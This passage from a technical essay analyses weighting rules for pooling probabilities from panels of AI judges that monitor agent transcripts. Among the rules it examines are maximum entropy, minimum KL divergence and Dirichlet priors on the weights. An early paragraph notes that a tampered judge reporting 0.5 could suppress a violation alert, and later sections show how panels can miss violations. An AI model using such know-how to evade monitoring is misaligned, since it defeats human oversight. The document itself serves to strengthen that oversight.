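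So for yes/no questions, the rule returns 0.5 if the judges' probabilities fall on both sides of 0.5, and otherwise returns the probability closest to 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab entered 0.5 whenever a judge's reply was unusable, which is harmless in many analyses. But under maximum-entropy weights, if the other judges all lean the same way, that placeholder gets all the weight and the panel returns 0.5. A judge that someone has tampered with could block the alert in the same way, by reporting 0.5 instead of a more suspicious zero.

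The yes/no case also shows that external Bayesianity fails under this choice of weights. Take the original panel, with C at 0.60, and the email that is four times as likely if there was no violation. If the reviewer pools first, C gets all the weight, and the email lowers the pooled probability from 0.60 to 0.273. If the reviewer updates first, the judges' probabilities become 0.826, 0.500 and 0.273, and the pooled probability is 0.500. The results differ because the email changes the weights as well as the probabilities.

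Now suppose the judges estimate a quantity and each gives a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A normal distribution's precision is one divided by its variance. The logarithmic pool of normal distributions is also normal, and its precision is the weighted average of the judges' precisions:

pooled precision = w₁/v₁ + w₂/v₂ + … + wₙ/vₙ

pooled entropy = ½ ln(2πe / pooled precision)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the judges' variances. The entropy is highest when the pooled precision is lowest, so the judge with the widest distribution gets all the weight. The means do not appear in either formula, so the judges' estimates have no effect on the weights.

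For example, ten judges estimate what percentage of an agent's commands exceeded its permissions. Nine say 20, with a standard deviation of 4, and one says 70, with a standard deviation of 5. Equal weights give 23.3, while maximum-entropy weights give 70. If all ten had a standard deviation of 5, every set of weights would produce the same entropy, and the rule would not choose between 20 and 70. Changing the tenth judge's standard deviation slightly would then make the answer 70 if it rose or 20 if it fell.

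Carvalho and colleagues warn of such ties in general terms. Maximising the entropy is not a convex problem, so it may have more than one solution. They suggest adding a constraint, such as a fixed mean for the pooled distribution, but say it is unclear which constraints would be enough. Somebody would also have to choose the constraint, which brings back the personal opinion the rule was supposed to avoid.

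### When the rule keeps more than one judge

With three or more outcomes, the rule may keep two judges who are equally confident in different outcomes. Suppose the possible verdicts are a serious violation, a minor violation and none. One judge gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.639. With equal weights, the pool is 0.425, 0.425 and 0.150, with an entropy of 1.012. Shifting weight toward either judge lowers the pool's entropy, because it favours that judge's preferred verdict, so the rule weights the two equally.

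Both judges can receive weight even when their probabilities don't mirror each other. If the second judge gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it is the less sure of the two, with an entropy of 0.950 against 0.639, but it doesn't get all the weight. The maximum-entropy weights are about 0.32 for the first judge and 0.68 for the second, which give the pooled distribution an entropy of 1.053.

A general test distinguishes these cases from the earlier ones. Give judge m all the weight and then move a very small amount to judge i. Differentiating the entropy shows that it rises if

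Cov(ln pₘ, ln pᵢ) < Var(ln pₘ)

where the covariance and the variance are both taken over outcomes drawn from m's own distribution. The covariance is large when i favours the same outcomes as m and does so more strongly. Such a judge gets no weight from a small shift. That is what happens to A and B, which share C's view that there was a violation and are surer of it. In the mirrored example, the covariance is negative because the second judge favours an outcome that the first considers unlikely, so both stay. For two normal distributions, the covariance is vₘ/(2vᵢ) and the variance is ½, so the test again depends only on which judge has the larger variance.

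The test covers only small shifts in the weights. Because the problem isn't convex, a distant set of weights could still do better than giving all the weight to a judge who passes the test, so a program that applies the rule has to search the whole range of weights.

The way a team phrases its question can therefore determine how many judges it uses. If the team asked only whether there was any violation, the two mirrored judges would both give 0.9, and the choice of weights would not change the pooled result. If it asks how serious the violation was, each judge gets half the weight, and the pooled probability of some violation falls to 0.850, even though both judges still put it at 0.9.

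### The answer can depend on the scale

Jaynes himself pointed out a further problem for continuous quantities. Entropy changes when the same quantity is expressed on another scale, so the maximum-entropy answer can change too. A logarithmic pool with fixed weights that sum to one gives the same pooled opinion on any scale, but weights chosen by maximum entropy can depend on the scale.

The survival example shows how large the effect can be. A reliability engineer might prefer to work with the logarithm of the failure probability, because it separates one failure in a hundred from one in a thousand. On that scale, the entropy is 1.58 for the expert with the mean of 0.95 and 1.45 for the expert with the mean of 0.70, which reverses their order. The maximum-entropy weights become about 0.47 for the first, 0.53 for the second and zero for the other two. The pooled mean rises from 0.70 to 0.91,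 even though the experts' opinions are the same in both calculations.

On the log-odds scale, however, the rule again gives all the weight to the 0.70 expert. The entropy of a Beta distribution on that scale falls whenever either parameter rises, and this expert has the lowest value of both. So a change of scale doesn't always matter, but a team would have to check. Carvalho and colleagues leave open whether to judge experts' distributions on a transformed scale. Until that is settled, it is hard to call this rule's weights objective for continuous quantities. Yes/no verdicts don't have this problem, because their entropy depends only on the two probabilities.

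Another possible remedy is to change the pool. A linear pool gives the same result for yes/no questions, because weighted averages of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 also cover the range from 0.60 to 0.95, and entropy is again highest at 0.60. For continuous quantities, a linear pool of two distant bell curves is more spread out than either curve, so maximising entropy may keep both.

Kume, Villa and Walker (2022), in *Optimal Prior Pooling from Expert Opinions*, argue that a close relative of the rule fails for the linear pool too. They minimise Fisher information, which is low when a density is smooth and spread out, and conclude that the minimum always gives one expert all the weight. This doesn't follow from their argument, which relies on the fact that a mixture's Fisher information is at most the weighted average of the experts'. The mixture can still have less than either expert. For example,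 any mixture of two normal distributions with the same variance and different means has less Fisher information than each has alone.

Their alternative averages the square roots of the densities and then squares the result, which allows some coefficients to be negative without producing negative probabilities. The best coefficients come from a standard matrix calculation, and if the experts all differ, the solution generally combines them. A negative coefficient would be awkward in oversight, though, because it is hard to explain to a reviewer why the system subtracted one judge's opinion from the others'.

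### Whether caution is a good enough reason

The best defence of maximum-entropy weights is that they limit how wrong one can be. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, emphasise that, given a set of distributions that might be true, the one with the highest entropy has the smallest worst-case expected loss under the log score.

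For the three judges, suppose the true probability of a violation lies between 0.60 and 0.95. Reporting 0.60 has a worst-case expected loss of 0.673, while reporting the equal-weight pool's 0.829 has an expected loss of 0.819 if the truth is 0.60. The rule's preference for vague judges therefore protects against the worst case. But if A is right and the truth is 0.95, reporting 0.60 has an expected loss of 0.531, compared with 0.266 for reporting 0.829.

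The result covers only truths within the judges' range, and it is specific to the log score. Grünwald and Dawid extend it to other losses, but each loss needs its own version of entropy. A monitoring team has to decide whether to wake someone, and missing a serious violation may be much worse than making an unnecessary call, so its real loss is not the log score.

The derivation for yes/no questions shows that, with an alert line above 0.5, the panel triggers an alert if and only if every judge reaches the line. With a line below 0.5, one judge at or above it is enough.

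With the threshold at 0.75, adding judges makes misses more likely. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of giving a real violation at least 0.75. One judge would miss 10% of violations, three judges with independent errors would miss 27%, and nine would miss 61%. Real judges share many of their errors, so the increase would be smaller. If nine judges behaved like two independent ones, as Kohli's estimate very roughly suggests, the panel would miss 19%, nearly twice the rate of one judge.

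So caution is not a good reason for the rule when the threshold is above 0.5 and a missed violation is the more serious error. The rule avoids an unjustified claim that something is wrong, but it also leaves the transcript unread, which in practice treats the agent as innocent.

One could correctly object that the alert line is at fault. Taken at face value, a line at 0.75 makes sense only if a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, since that is when the expected harms balance. A team that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should set the line at 0.10. With that line, maximum-entropy weights do protect against misses, but they also bring more false alarms. If each judge has a 5% chance of reaching the line on a harmless transcript, three independent judges would trigger a false alarm on 14% of such transcripts and nine on 37%. A team might accept that for a small number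 of dangerous agents, but it could then simply use the rule "alert if any judge reaches 0.10", which everyone would understand.

Overconfidence is another argument for the rule. If A and B are as overconfident as the token probabilities in Landesberg's test, C's 0.60 may be the best-calibrated probability on the panel. That could well be true of some panels, but the rule can't distinguish a well-calibrated judge from one that didn't understand the transcript, because both might give 0.60. Shrinking every judge's log-odds corrects overconfidence more directly and discards nobody. For instance, halving the average log-odds of the three judges gives a pooled probability of 0.688. That is also below the alert line, but a higher probability from A or B would raise it, whereas under maximum-entropy weights changes in A's or B's probability have no effect while both stay above 0.60.

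The defence starts from not knowing which judge is reliable, so it seems more natural to apply Jaynes's reasoning to the weights themselves. Nothing distinguishes the judges, so swapping their names shouldn't change the weights, and only equal weights meet that condition. Equal weights also have the highest entropy, so maximising the entropy of the weights keeps all three judges. Maximising the entropy of the pooled verdict instead gives C all the weight, as if we knew a great deal about the judges.

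Equal weights also keep the guaranteed gain over trusting a judge picked at random, which *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes. For the three judges, that gain was 0.074 under the log score. When C has all the weight, the gain is zero, because the random pick is always C and the pool is C's own answer. Satopää notes in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that forecasting researchers agree that combined predictions typically beat individual ones, but not on how to combine them. A team that uses maximum-entropy weights for yes/no verdicts pays for several judges but loses the benefit of combining them whenever they all lean the same way.

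## Minimum-divergence weights and why a zero weight can mislead

The minimum-KL rule chooses weights solely to keep the pooled verdict close to the judges' own verdicts, a distance the maximum-entropy rule ignores. Koliander and colleagues suggest it when there is no basis for rating the judges' reliability, because it needs no data. Like maximum entropy, it often sets some weights to zero, but under this rule a judge with zero weight can still determine whether the human gets an alert.

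### The three judges again

The minimum-KL weights minimize the sum of KL(judge||pool) over all judges, where the pool is the logarithmic pool formed with those weights.

With equal weights, A, B and C (0.95, 0.80 and 0.60) pool to 0.829. The divergences are 0.068 for A, 0.003 for B and 0.146 for C, which add up to 0.217. C accounts for most of the total, so moving the pool toward C reduces it, up to the point where the extra loss for A cancels the gain. To find that point, let q be the pooled probability. The part of the total that depends on q is

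−(p₁ + … + pₙ) ln q − (n − p₁ − … − pₙ) ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, the plain average of the judges' probabilities. The logarithmic pool can always equal this average, because its log-odds can take any value between the lowest and the highest judge's. For the panel, the average is 0.783 and the total falls to 0.196.

So on a yes/no question the minimum-KL rule returns the plain average of the judges' probabilities, provided that no judge gives exactly 0 or 1. A team that chooses the logarithmic pool for its properties and then sets the weights this way gets the equal-weight linear pool instead. That pool is not externally Bayesian, so updating on the email that might have authorised the agent's actions again gives 0.475 or 0.533, depending on whether the team updates before or after pooling.

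The rule also gives a nearly certain judge less influence than equal weights do, which may be welcome. With two judges at 0.95 and a third at 0.0001, it returns 0.633, where equal weights in the logarithmic pool gave 0.248. But if the third judge gives exactly zero, any positive weight on it makes the pooled probability zero and the other two judges' divergences infinite. The rule must then give that judge no weight, so it returns 0.95. A slight increase in the third judge's certainty that the agent is innocent can therefore trigger the alert, so this rule still needs a limit that keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1.

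### A zero weight on a judge that matters

The average fixes the pooled log-odds at 1.285, but many sets of weights produce that number:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Pooled probability | Effective number of weighted judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.897 | 0.103 | 0.783 | 1.2 |
| 0.346 | 0 | 0.654 | 0.783 | 1.8 |
| 0.211 | 0.351 | 0.438 | 0.783 | 2.8 |

Rounded to two decimals, the first two rows are (0, 0.90, 0.10) and (0.35, 0, 0.65). Both minimise the total, as does any mixture of them, such as the third row. The rule therefore doesn't determine which weights to use. A program might return weights that discard A, discard B or use all three judges, depending on where it starts its search.

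Suppose the log shows the first row. If A had instead given 0.80, the average would have been 0.733 and the human would have received no alert. A's weight could still have been zero, with B's falling to 0.618 and C's rising to 0.382. A's probability affects the result because it is one of the three terms in the sum that determines the weights.

Removing a judge can mean two things here. If the weights stay as they are in the first row, removing A changes nothing, so A counts as discarded. If the team removes A before running the rule, the result is the average of B and C, which is 0.70 and below the alert line. The second meaning is the relevant one for a team deciding whether to keep paying for A, because the rule would set new weights for every transcript.

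C, by contrast, needs a weight of at least 0.103 in every solution, because A and B alone can't produce anything below 0.80. Each judge's probability still counts for exactly one third of the average, so C is no more influential than the others.

### Why the pool is unique and the weights may not be

Carvalho and colleagues prove that only one pooled distribution minimises the summed divergence. Let Z again be the total of the weighted products in the pool's formula. For n judges, the summed divergence equals n ln Z plus terms that are linear in the weights, and ln Z is convex, meaning it never curves downward as the weights change. If two optimal sets of weights gave different pools, ln Z would curve upward somewhere between them, and the weights halfway between would give a smaller sum, which contradicts their being optimal. If the two sets give the same pool, ln Z doesn't curve between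 them, so both can be optimal.

Different weights can give the same pool when there are more judges than outcomes, because a pool over k outcomes is fully described by k − 1 log-ratios, while n judges have n − 1 weights that can vary freely. For example, nine judges answering a yes/no question have eight free weights, but their pool is a single probability. A program can always match their average using just two judges, one on each side of it, and give the other seven zero weight. On a scale from 1 to 5, three judges will usually have only one set of minimum-KL weights, but nine may have many.

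Identical judges cause the same problem at any panel size. Lee and colleagues point out that replacing a judge with several copies that share its weight leaves the pool unchanged. That holds for fixed weights, but under the minimum-KL rule each copy also adds its own term to the sum. Adding a second copy of C would lower the panel's average from 0.783 to 0.738, enough to cancel the alert.

### The survival example

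Carvalho and colleagues report minimum-KL weights for four experts who estimated a unit's survival probability. The expert with a mean of 0.95 received a weight of 0.04, the one with a mean of 0.80 received 0.96, and the other two received zero. Carvalho and colleagues write that the method "suggests to discard two of the opinions".

Applying the pool's formula to the published Beta parameters shows how little those zeros mean. The weights give first and second parameters of

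0.04 × 18.10 + 0.96 × 3.44 = 4.03

0.04 × 0.955 + 0.96 × 0.860 = 0.864

Weights of about 0.10, 0, 0.07 and 0.83 give the same pooled distribution, Beta(4.03, 0.864). The expert who had 0.96 of the weight now has none, and the two experts who had zero weight now have positive weights.

This works because the 0.80 expert's distribution is itself a logarithmic pool of the other three, with weights of about 0.064 on the 0.95 expert, 0.068 on the 0.90 expert and 0.868 on the 0.70 expert. Redistributing any weight on the 0.80 expert to the other three in those proportions leaves the pool unchanged. A weight of 0.96 therefore doesn't show that this expert was necessary for the panel's answer.

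The published weights are also slightly off the minimum. The table compares them with some alternatives, using the same parameters:

| Weights on the experts with means 0.95, 0.80, 0.90, 0.70 | Pooled distribution | Mean | Summed KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.96, 0, 0 (published) | Beta(4.03, 0.864) | 0.823 | 1.022 |
| 0.10, 0, 0.07, 0.83 | Beta(4.03, 0.864) | 0.823 | 1.022 |
| 0.13, 0, 0, 0.87 (recomputed minimum) | Beta(4.03, 0.862) | 0.824 | 1.020 |
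| 0, 0, 0, 1 (maximum entropy) | Beta(1.98, 0.848) | 0.700 | 1.710 |
| Equal weights | Beta(7.96, 0.897) | 0.899 | 1.986 |

The recomputed minimum has only one set of weights, unlike the published solution. It gives zero weight to the expert who had 0.96 in the published solution, and 0.87 to an expert who had zero there. Yet the two pools are almost the same, and the difference wouldn't matter to anyone making a decision about the unit. Two analysts could therefore follow the same rule, get practically the same answer, and give opposite accounts of which experts they had relied on.

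The published weights are the best possible if the last two experts' weights stay at zero, so the search probably got stuck there. In an appendix, de Carvalho and colleagues call both the maximum-entropy and the minimum-KL problems numerically unstable and describe starting the search from 1,000 widely scattered points. An early version of their paper gave all the maximum-entropy weight to the 0.80 expert, although the 0.70 expert's distribution has higher entropy; the later version corrects this. Careful statisticians had these problems with only four experts and a two-parameter distribution, so a monitoring team should not assume that its own optimiser has found the right zeros.

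The 0.90 expert has zero weight in both the published and recomputed solutions. But if nobody had consulted that expert, the minimum-KL pool would have had a mean of 0.80 instead of 0.82, because, as with judge A, the opinion counts in the sum even when its weight is zero.

Nine of the ten units survived. The published pool's marginal likelihood for that result was 0.223, which is better than the 0.163 for maximum entropy but worse than the 0.254 for equal weights. The order of pooling and updating matters here too. Updating the published pool on the ten trials gives a mean of 0.875. If each expert updates first, the published weights change to 0.17 and 0.83 for the first two experts and stay at zero for the others, and the mean is 0.888.

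### Why wide distributions get the weight

The minimum-KL rule chooses among logarithmic pools but, oddly, measures distance by KL(judge||pool), the divergence that the linear pool minimises. In effect, it selects the logarithmic pool closest to the equal-weight linear pool.

On a yes/no question, the logarithmic pool can match the linear pool exactly. For continuous quantities it usually can't, because the linear pool of experts who disagree is often wider than any logarithmic pool of their opinions. The minimum-divergence rule therefore tends to favour wide distributions, though it also favours weights that keep the pooled mean near the average of the experts' means.

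In the earlier example, nine judges estimated that 20% of an agent's commands exceeded its permissions, and one, slightly less sure, estimated 70%. Maximum-entropy weights returned 70%. Minimum-KL weights give the dissenting judge a weight of about 0.18 and return 26.2%, close to the plain mean of 25%. Any split of the remaining 0.82 among the other nine judges gives the same answer, so a program could assign all of it to one of them and report zeros for the other eight.

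De Carvalho and colleagues found this preference for width in real data when they pooled six Brazilian studies of HIV prevalence among men who have sex with men. They wrote each study's result first as a Beta distribution and then as a normal distribution with nearly the same mean and interval. Both times, the minimum-KL rule kept only two studies, with estimates of about 7% and about 24%. The second had 461 participants, the fewest of the six, and so the widest interval. The largest study, with 1,165 participants, also had an estimate of 24% but got no weight.

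The split of weight between those two studies depended on whether the distributions were Beta or normal. The study at 7% had a weight of 0.53 in the Beta version, which gave a pooled prevalence of 13.4%, and 0.17 in the normal version, which gave 16.0%. In an AI panel that estimates a quantity, an engineer's choice of distribution for storing a judge's answer can therefore change that judge's weight threefold.

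Reversing the divergence removes the problem. Equal weights always minimise the sum of KL(pool||judge), by the identity showing that the logarithmic pool is the distribution closest to the judges, and they give the panel a result of 0.829. Carvalho and colleagues write that this version "would not lead to a unique solution", but the identity shows that the pooled distribution is unique, even if other weights can sometimes reproduce it. They also concede that the choice of what to sum is "ultimately arbitrary" and defend theirs because it makes the optimisation convex, which helps with computation but doesn't show which judges deserve weight.

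The names can also cause mistakes. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) uses "forward" for KL(judge||pool), while Lee and colleagues use it for KL(pool||judge). A team that asks an engineer for "forward KL weights" could get either rule, so it is safer to write out the formula.

### Measuring the distance from a reference

Rufo and colleagues compare the pool with a reference distribution instead of with the judges. In Carvalho and colleagues' description, the method starts with the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who wants to assume little. For a survival probability, this is Beta(½, ½), with a mean of 0.5. For each possible test result, one updates this prior to get a reference posterior in which the data dominate, and calculates KL(posterior||pool). Because the result is unknown before the test, one averages the divergence over all possible results,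 weighted by their probabilities under the Jeffreys prior, and chooses the pool's weights to minimise that average.

It sounds as if the imagined data should help to identify the better experts. They don't, because averaging the posteriors over all possible results gives back the prior. Writing out the expectation gives

average of KL(posterior||pool) = KL(Jeffreys prior||pool) + constant

The constant does not depend on the weights, and the number of trials does not affect which weights the rule chooses. It picks the logarithmic pool closest to the Jeffreys prior.

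In the survival example, the experts with means of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 have divergences from that prior of 21.1, 8.38, 2.48 and 0.95, respectively. No combination of experts has a lower divergence than the expert with a mean of 0.70 alone, so that expert gets all the weight. This agrees with the solution that Carvalho and colleagues take from *A Bayesian approach to aggregate experts’ initial information* (Rufo, Pérez and Martín, 2012). The result also explains why Rufo and colleagues found that, without other information, their method generally selects the most diffuse pooled prior.

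With the actual result of nine survivors in ten, minimising the same divergence would give weight to different experts. The 0.90 expert would get about 0.64 and the 0.70 expert about 0.36, and the pooled mean would be 0.87. But a team that chose its weights this way and then updated the pool on the same ten trials would count those trials twice.

The pooled distribution is again unique, by the same convexity argument, but Carvalho and colleagues note that the optimal weights might not be. If the uninformative prior is improper, meaning that it can't be rescaled to a total probability of one, the average over test results has no proper weights. Rufo and colleagues offer an alternative procedure for this case.

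On a yes/no question, this rule is identical to maximum entropy when the reference is 0.5, and it returns 0.60 for the three judges. It also returns 0.60 when the reference is a base rate of 0.01, because that is still the closest pooled probability to the reference.

### When a zero can be taken at face value

In the survival example, no other weights reproduce the maximum-entropy solution. The 0.70 expert has the smallest value for both Beta parameters, so giving any weight to another expert raises both of the pool's parameters. No other weights reproduce the reference rule's pool either, or the pool that gives C full weight on the AI panel.

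Under maximum entropy, a judge with zero weight also has no effect on the answer. A can change its probability from 0.95 to 0.80 and the panel still returns 0.60. Under minimum-KL weights, the same change cancels the alert, even if A's weight was zero before and after. A logged weight of zero can therefore mean that a judge had no effect or that it had as much effect as any other judge.

Carvalho and colleagues consider the defence that some experts can be discarded because a few may summarise the whole group. The minimum-KL results support this, since two judges can reproduce the average of nine. But all nine must be consulted first to find those two and their weights. If a team then dropped the seven judges with zero weight, the pool for the next transcript would be the average of the remaining two, which is not necessarily the average all nine would have given.

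A team should therefore test how much each judge influences the pooled result. It can change or remove one judge's answer, rerun the weight rule from the start, and see whether the probability or the alert changes. The team can't learn this from the weights alone, or from the effective number of weighted judges, which ranged from 1.2 to 2.8 for the same verdict of 0.783.

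## Putting a prior on the weights

The maximum-entropy and minimum-KL rules each return a single set of weights, which can't represent uncertainty about which judges are reliable. Carvalho and colleagues propose putting a probability distribution on the weights and updating it with data. They argue that this respects Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give zero probability to something that could be true, because every expert keeps a chance of receiving some weight.

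In the survival example, their prior on the weights gives the four experts nearly equal weights on average, whereas maximum entropy gave one expert all the weight. The averages are taken over many possible sets of weights, and about half of those sets give one expert more than 90% of the weight, so near-equal averages don't show that the prior keeps every expert.

### How the model works

The model describes how the data could arise. First, a set of weights w is drawn from the prior. The logarithmic pool then combines the experts' distributions using those weights, and the unknown quantity, such as a survival probability, is drawn from the pooled distribution. Finally, the data, such as the number of survivors in ten trials, are drawn from a distribution that depends on that quantity.

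Bayes' rule then runs this backwards. For any set of weights, let m(w) be the marginal likelihood, the probability that the pool with those weights gave to the observed data. The updated distribution is

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × m(w)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Weights gain probability if their pool predicted the data well. The same calculation updates the unknown quantity, by averaging its posterior over all the sets of weights.

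In the survival example this is easy to compute, because the pool is a Beta distribution and a standard formula gives m(w). One can draw many sets of weights from the prior, calculate m(w) for each, and average the sets, counting each in proportion to its m(w).

Carvalho and colleagues consider two kinds of prior. The Dirichlet distribution is simple but may be too rigid. The logistic-normal distribution puts a multivariate normal distribution on the logarithms of the ratios between weights. It can also express beliefs about pairs of judges, for example that two judges from the same company are likely to be reliable or unreliable together.

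Someone still has to use judgement to choose the prior. Manderson and Goudie (2022), in *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding*, cite this work but set their weights subjectively. They consider universal recommendations impossible and advise plotting the pooled distribution to check whether it represents what one knows.

Without labels, the method can still pool the panel of three AI judges (0.95, 0.80 and 0.60) by averaging the pooled probability over the prior. The average is 0.817 under Dirichlet(1,1,1) and about 0.79 under Dirichlet(1/10,1/10,1/10). Both averages trigger the alert and lie between the linear pool's 0.783 and the equal-weight logarithmic pool's 0.829. The second is closer to the linear pool because many draws from that prior put almost all the weight on one judge, and averaging over those draws is nearly the same as averaging the judges' probabilities.

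The pool is no longer externally Bayesian when we average over the weights. An example is the email that is four times as likely if there was no violation. Under Dirichlet(1,1,1), updating the panel's 0.817 on the email gives 0.527, while updating each judge first and then averaging over the same prior gives 0.544. The first result is lower because Bayes' rule, applied to the whole model, also moves some weight towards C, the judge who was least convinced of a violation. Carvalho and colleagues count external Bayesianity among the main reasons to use the logarithmic pool, but here it holds only for each fixed set of weights.

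### Why the normalising constant has to stay

The constant c in the logarithmic pool depends on the weights, so it varies when the weights are unknown. It therefore can't be dropped and recovered by rescaling at the end, as constants can in most Bayesian calculations.

Labelled yes/no cases show what goes wrong without it. Suppose a human has determined whether each of many transcripts contains a violation. Without c, a set of weights would score the sum, over all transcripts, of

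w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + wₙ ln pₙ

where pᵢ is the probability that judge i gave to the correct verdict. This is a plain weighted average of the judges' own log scores, so no combination can beat the best single judge, and the best-scoring weights would discard all the others (barring ties). Keeping c adds a term, −ln Z, for each transcript. It is zero if all the judges with weight agree and positive if they differ, so it credits the pool for combining different opinions. Leaving it out would build discarding into the calculation before anyone looked at the labels.

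A related problem arose with power priors, which raise the likelihood of data from an earlier study to a power between zero and one so that the study counts for less. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) notes that arbitrary constants could change the result in the original version. For example, the likelihood of nine survivors in ten trials can include a factor of ten, for the ten possible positions of the one failure, or leave it out. This choice normally makes no difference, but when the likelihood is raised to an unknown power δ, the factor becomes 10^δ, which favours large values of δ for no good reason.

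The constant Z can take a lot of computation for continuous quantities, because each candidate set of weights may need its own integral. *Locking and Quacking* (Yao, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by scoring weights with the Hyvärinen score, which doesn't need Z because it uses only the slope and curvature of the log density. That score works only for continuous outcomes, but yes/no verdicts don't need it because Z is then the sum of two products.

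### Near-equal averages from lopsided draws

Carvalho and colleagues obtained these average weights after observing that nine of ten units survived. Both priors treat the four experts identically, and the Dirichlet's parameters are all 1/10. The last row shows Bayesian model averaging, which assumes that one expert's distribution is right and calculates the probability that each is the right one.

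| Method | Expert 0.95 | Expert 0.80 | Expert 0.90 | Expert 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet prior | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Logistic-normal prior | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Model averaging | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The Dirichlet row has an effective number of weighted judges of 3.98 out of a possible 4, so the average weights are nearly equal. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to the equal-weight pool having a mean of 0.90, exactly the observed survival rate. A simpler explanation is that the averages started at 0.25 each because the prior is symmetric, and ten trials could hardly move them. The observed result had a probability of 0.254 under the equal-weight pool and 0.256 under the expert with a mean of 0.90, so the data can't show whether it is better to use all four experts equally or only that one.

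The averages also hide what the individual draws look like. For a Dirichlet distribution with n experts and every parameter equal to x, the expected sum of the squared weights is (x + 1)/(nx + 1). The table uses this formula and the Beta distribution that each single weight follows:

| Prior on four weights | Average sum of squared weights | Draws with one expert above 0.90 | Chance that a given expert is below 0.01 |
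|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet(1/10) | 0.79 | 53% | 49% |
| Dirichlet(1) | 0.40 | 0.4% | 3% |
| Equal weights, fixed | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

A sum of 0.79 corresponds to an effective number of 1.3 judges, and a sum of 0.40 to 2.5. A typical draw from Dirichlet(1/10) therefore comes close to discarding all but one judge. The weights are equal on average only because each judge is equally likely to be the one kept.

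The ten trials change this only a little. The marginal likelihood ranges from 0.163 for the expert with a mean of 0.70 to about 0.26 for the best weights, so the data favour one set of weights over another by a factor of at most about 1.6. In roughly half of the posterior draws, one expert still has more than 90% of the weight. Carvalho and colleagues warn that relying only on the posterior means can be misleading.

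The prior formally satisfies Cromwell's rule because it never sets a weight to exactly zero, but a weight of 0.001 usually has the same effect as zero. The method keeps every judge in the sense that it averages over all the possibilities for which judges to keep, so the pooled result reflects the uncertainty about that choice.

That uncertainty is useful because it lets the pooled interval reflect the studies' disagreement. The six Brazilian studies of HIV prevalence had estimates from about 7% to 24%, but equal weights gave 15.0% with an interval from 12.5% to 17.6%. The Dirichlet prior that de Carvalho and colleagues used gave 14.4% with an interval from 6.6% to 25.3%, which covers that range. Writing the studies' results as normal instead of Beta distributions changed this only to 13.3%, with an interval from 6.3% to 25.0%. The minimum-KL weights were far more sensitive to the same change.

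One published comparison overstates the method's performance, though. Carvalho and colleagues report a marginal likelihood of 0.255 for the hierarchical pool, slightly better than the 0.254 for equal weights. They calculated it from the posterior average of the weights, which had already been fitted to the ten trials. Averaging the marginal likelihood over the prior instead, as a real prediction requires, gives a value between 0.217 and 0.254, so the method predicted the trial results no better than equal weights did.

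### What a single unknown quantity can teach

Carvalho and colleagues also simulated a case in which the experts disagree strongly. Three experts give Beta distributions for a proportion, with means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each distribution has a standard deviation equal to a fifth of its mean.

Under Dirichlet(1,1,1), most of the pooled distributions end up near that of the first expert, whose mean is 0.1. The two parameters of a Beta distribution work like counts of past successes and failures, and the pool takes a weighted average of the experts' parameters. The two parameters add up to 224 for the first expert, 24 for the second and 1.8 for the third. Equal weights give a pooled mean of 0.14, and giving the first expert a tenth of the weight and the third the other nine tenths only raises it to 0.15. A prior that treats the weights symmetrically therefore still favors the most concentrated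 distribution, which dominates the pool unless its weight is close to zero.

Dirichlet(1/10) produces pools near each of the three experts' opinions, since many of its draws put almost all the weight on one expert. But the resulting prior for the proportion has several peaks, so it loses log-concavity, one of the logarithmic pool's advantages. Carvalho and colleagues note that if the prior rarely produces a pool close to one expert's own opinion, that expert can't gain much weight even from overwhelming data. So for the data to single out the right expert, the prior must give enough probability to weights that almost discard the others.

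They then checked the model's calibration by simulating 1,000 data sets of ten observations from it and fitting the model to each one. The true weights fell within the posterior distributions about as often as they should. This is good evidence that the calculations are correct, but it doesn't show that the data provide much information about the weights, because a method that ignored the data and always returned the prior would also pass.

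When half of the observations are successes, the second expert is the right one. After ten observations, the posterior still puts some probability on each expert having nearly all the weight. After 10,000, it concentrates around the second expert, but substantial uncertainty remains.

More data would not remove it, because once the proportion is known exactly, the posterior for the weights becomes proportional to the prior times the pooled density at that value. If the proportion is 0.5, the second expert's density is 3.87 and the third's is 0.24, so unlimited data favour the second expert alone over the third alone by a factor of about 16. A pool that gives each of them half the weight has a density of 2.75, so the same data favour the second expert alone over that pool by a factor of only 1.4.

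The prior still matters in this limit. In a two-expert simulation by de Carvalho and colleagues, the true mean is 2. Both experts give normal distributions, one centred on 2 and the other on 1, which is four of its own standard deviations below the true mean. Even if the true mean were known exactly, the wrong expert would have an average weight of about 0.17 under a uniform prior and about 0.03 under a Beta(1/10,1/10) prior.

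Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, prove a result that helps to explain this. They put a Beta(p,q) prior on an unknown exponent applied to data from an earlier study. Even if a new study agrees perfectly with the earlier one and both are enormous, the exponent's distribution gets no further than about Beta(p + ½, q), rather than concentrating near one as might be expected. With a uniform prior, the average exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at most. In their real example, two trials comparing two drugs for diarrhoea had nearly identical results, and the exponent's distribution hardly changed from the prior.

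This also applies to a logarithmic pool in which one expert is informative and the other gives a flat distribution, because the pool is then the informative distribution raised to its weight, which is a power prior. Even unlimited data that agree perfectly with the informative expert provide little information about how much weight that expert should get.

Pawel and colleagues compare the problem to estimating how much studies vary from only two studies. The "unit of information" is the data set, and adding patients to each trial doesn't add data sets. Similarly, ten thousand observations of one proportion still test the experts only once, because each gave only one opinion.

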